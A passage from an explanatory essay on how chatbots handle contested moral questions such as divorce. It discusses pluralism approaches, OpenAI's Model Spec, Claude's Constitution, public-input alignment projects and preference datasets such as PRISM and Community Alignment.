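The distributional approach is useful for simulating a survey, but it makes little sense for giving advice, because each user would get one verdict chosen more or less at random. The Overton approach suits a user who states no perspective of her own.

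However, models have trouble covering the range of views. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of 31 values, including the ten Schwartz values. Its method selects the six most relevant to a question, adjusts the model's internal activity to produce a comment based on each, and combines the comments. On general test questions, the responses covered 30.3 percent of the relevant values, compared with 30.0 percent for a rival method that prompts the model to play different people. On health questions, the method raised ChatGPT's coverage from 26.7 to 39.1 percent. In both cases, most of the relevant values were still missing. The study used older models such as Llama 2, and newer ones may do better.

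Even with full coverage, someone would still have to decide which views to include. Few people would want a chatbot to present slavery as a question with two respectable sides. A chatbot that stays neutral about divorce can also seem partisan to a believer who considers divorce a sin, because it treats God's command as one opinion among several.

Supporters of the fair-procedure approach can reply that an answer doesn't have to please everyone, as long as people with different beliefs have reason to accept it. A chatbot can explain why the Catholic Church considers a valid marriage indissoluble without treating the doctrine as a matter of taste. Human rights can set limits, so that the chatbot doesn't give equal standing to the view that a husband may use force to keep his wife. Gabriel also warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality, because people today may be making serious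 moral errors, which is another reason for a chatbot to explain the arguments instead of only giving a verdict.

### What developers do

OpenAI and Anthropic combine fixed limits with room for different views. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, commits the company not to let people use them to undermine human autonomy or to exclude others on a large scale. OpenAI also promises to be open about significant changes in the models' behaviour, such as those made because of local laws, especially if the changes could affect fundamental human rights.

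Within these limits, the models follow instructions from OpenAI, from developers and from users, in that order of authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a reason for this. If the company trained models to decide which instructions to follow based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". On culturally sensitive questions, OpenAI encourages thoughtful answers that don't promote an agenda. A model following this policy would probably describe several views on divorce without choosing one. The company still makes a moral choice when it decides which questions its models should treat neutrally.

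Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) to train Claude. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. Anthropic also wants Claude to speak frankly and treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. A user who asks about divorce would therefore probably get help thinking through her own situation. Someone who wants moral guidance could object that this assumes the decision is hers alone.

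Both companies have also asked the public. In 2023, Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The voters fell into two opinion groups, and the researchers kept the statements that had enough support in both. About half of the concepts and values in the resulting constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. Requiring support from both groups protects a minority better than a simple majority vote does. But the researchers had to use their own judgement when turning the statements into training principles, and an American sample can't represent Georgians or Swedes.

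Anthropic has since held discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, according to its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*. Such discussions can uncover objections a survey would miss, but they can't show how many people share them. In its 2025 collective alignment project, OpenAI asked a broader sample of more than 1,000 people in various countries to judge possible responses, then compared their judgements with its Model Spec. The judgements mostly agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed some passages where they did not.

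In all these cases, the company decides what to do with the results. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic doesn't explain who is in charge of changes to the document or who must approve them. That is a serious gap by Gabriel's standard of legitimacy, because users can't endorse or reject a change if they have no part in the decision.

### Which answers people prefer

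Value surveys don't measure how people want a chatbot to behave, but some newer studies do. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk and colleagues had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. Many of the 8,011 conversations are about values and controversial topics. The researchers also recorded each person's background and stated preferences, so others can study which people prefer which answers. But the sample averages only 20 people per country, and many participants come from Britain and the United States, so most countries have far too few participants to give a reliable national mean.

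In *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture*, a Meta study with larger national samples, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 models. When training a model, developers usually learn what people want by asking them to choose between several of its answers. The answers were so alike that people's choices could not reveal their differences, even on the two dimensions of the Inglehart-Welzel map. If every answer treats divorce as a private matter, a user who considers it wrong can only pick the best-written one.

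The researchers therefore prompted a model to write different answers to the same question, and used these to collect the Community Alignment dataset, which contains almost 200,000 comparisons from the five countries. The dataset gives developers a better picture of what people disagree about, though people may still choose an answer for reasons that have little to do with values.

Dönmez and Falenska found the same weakness in much of the alignment literature. In 75 of the 281 papers they reviewed, researchers treated alignment mainly as satisfying preferences, and they typically inferred people's values from ratings instead of asking about them directly. A Georgian who prefers a balanced answer about divorce may agree with it or may just find it kinder than the alternatives, and her rating would be the same either way.
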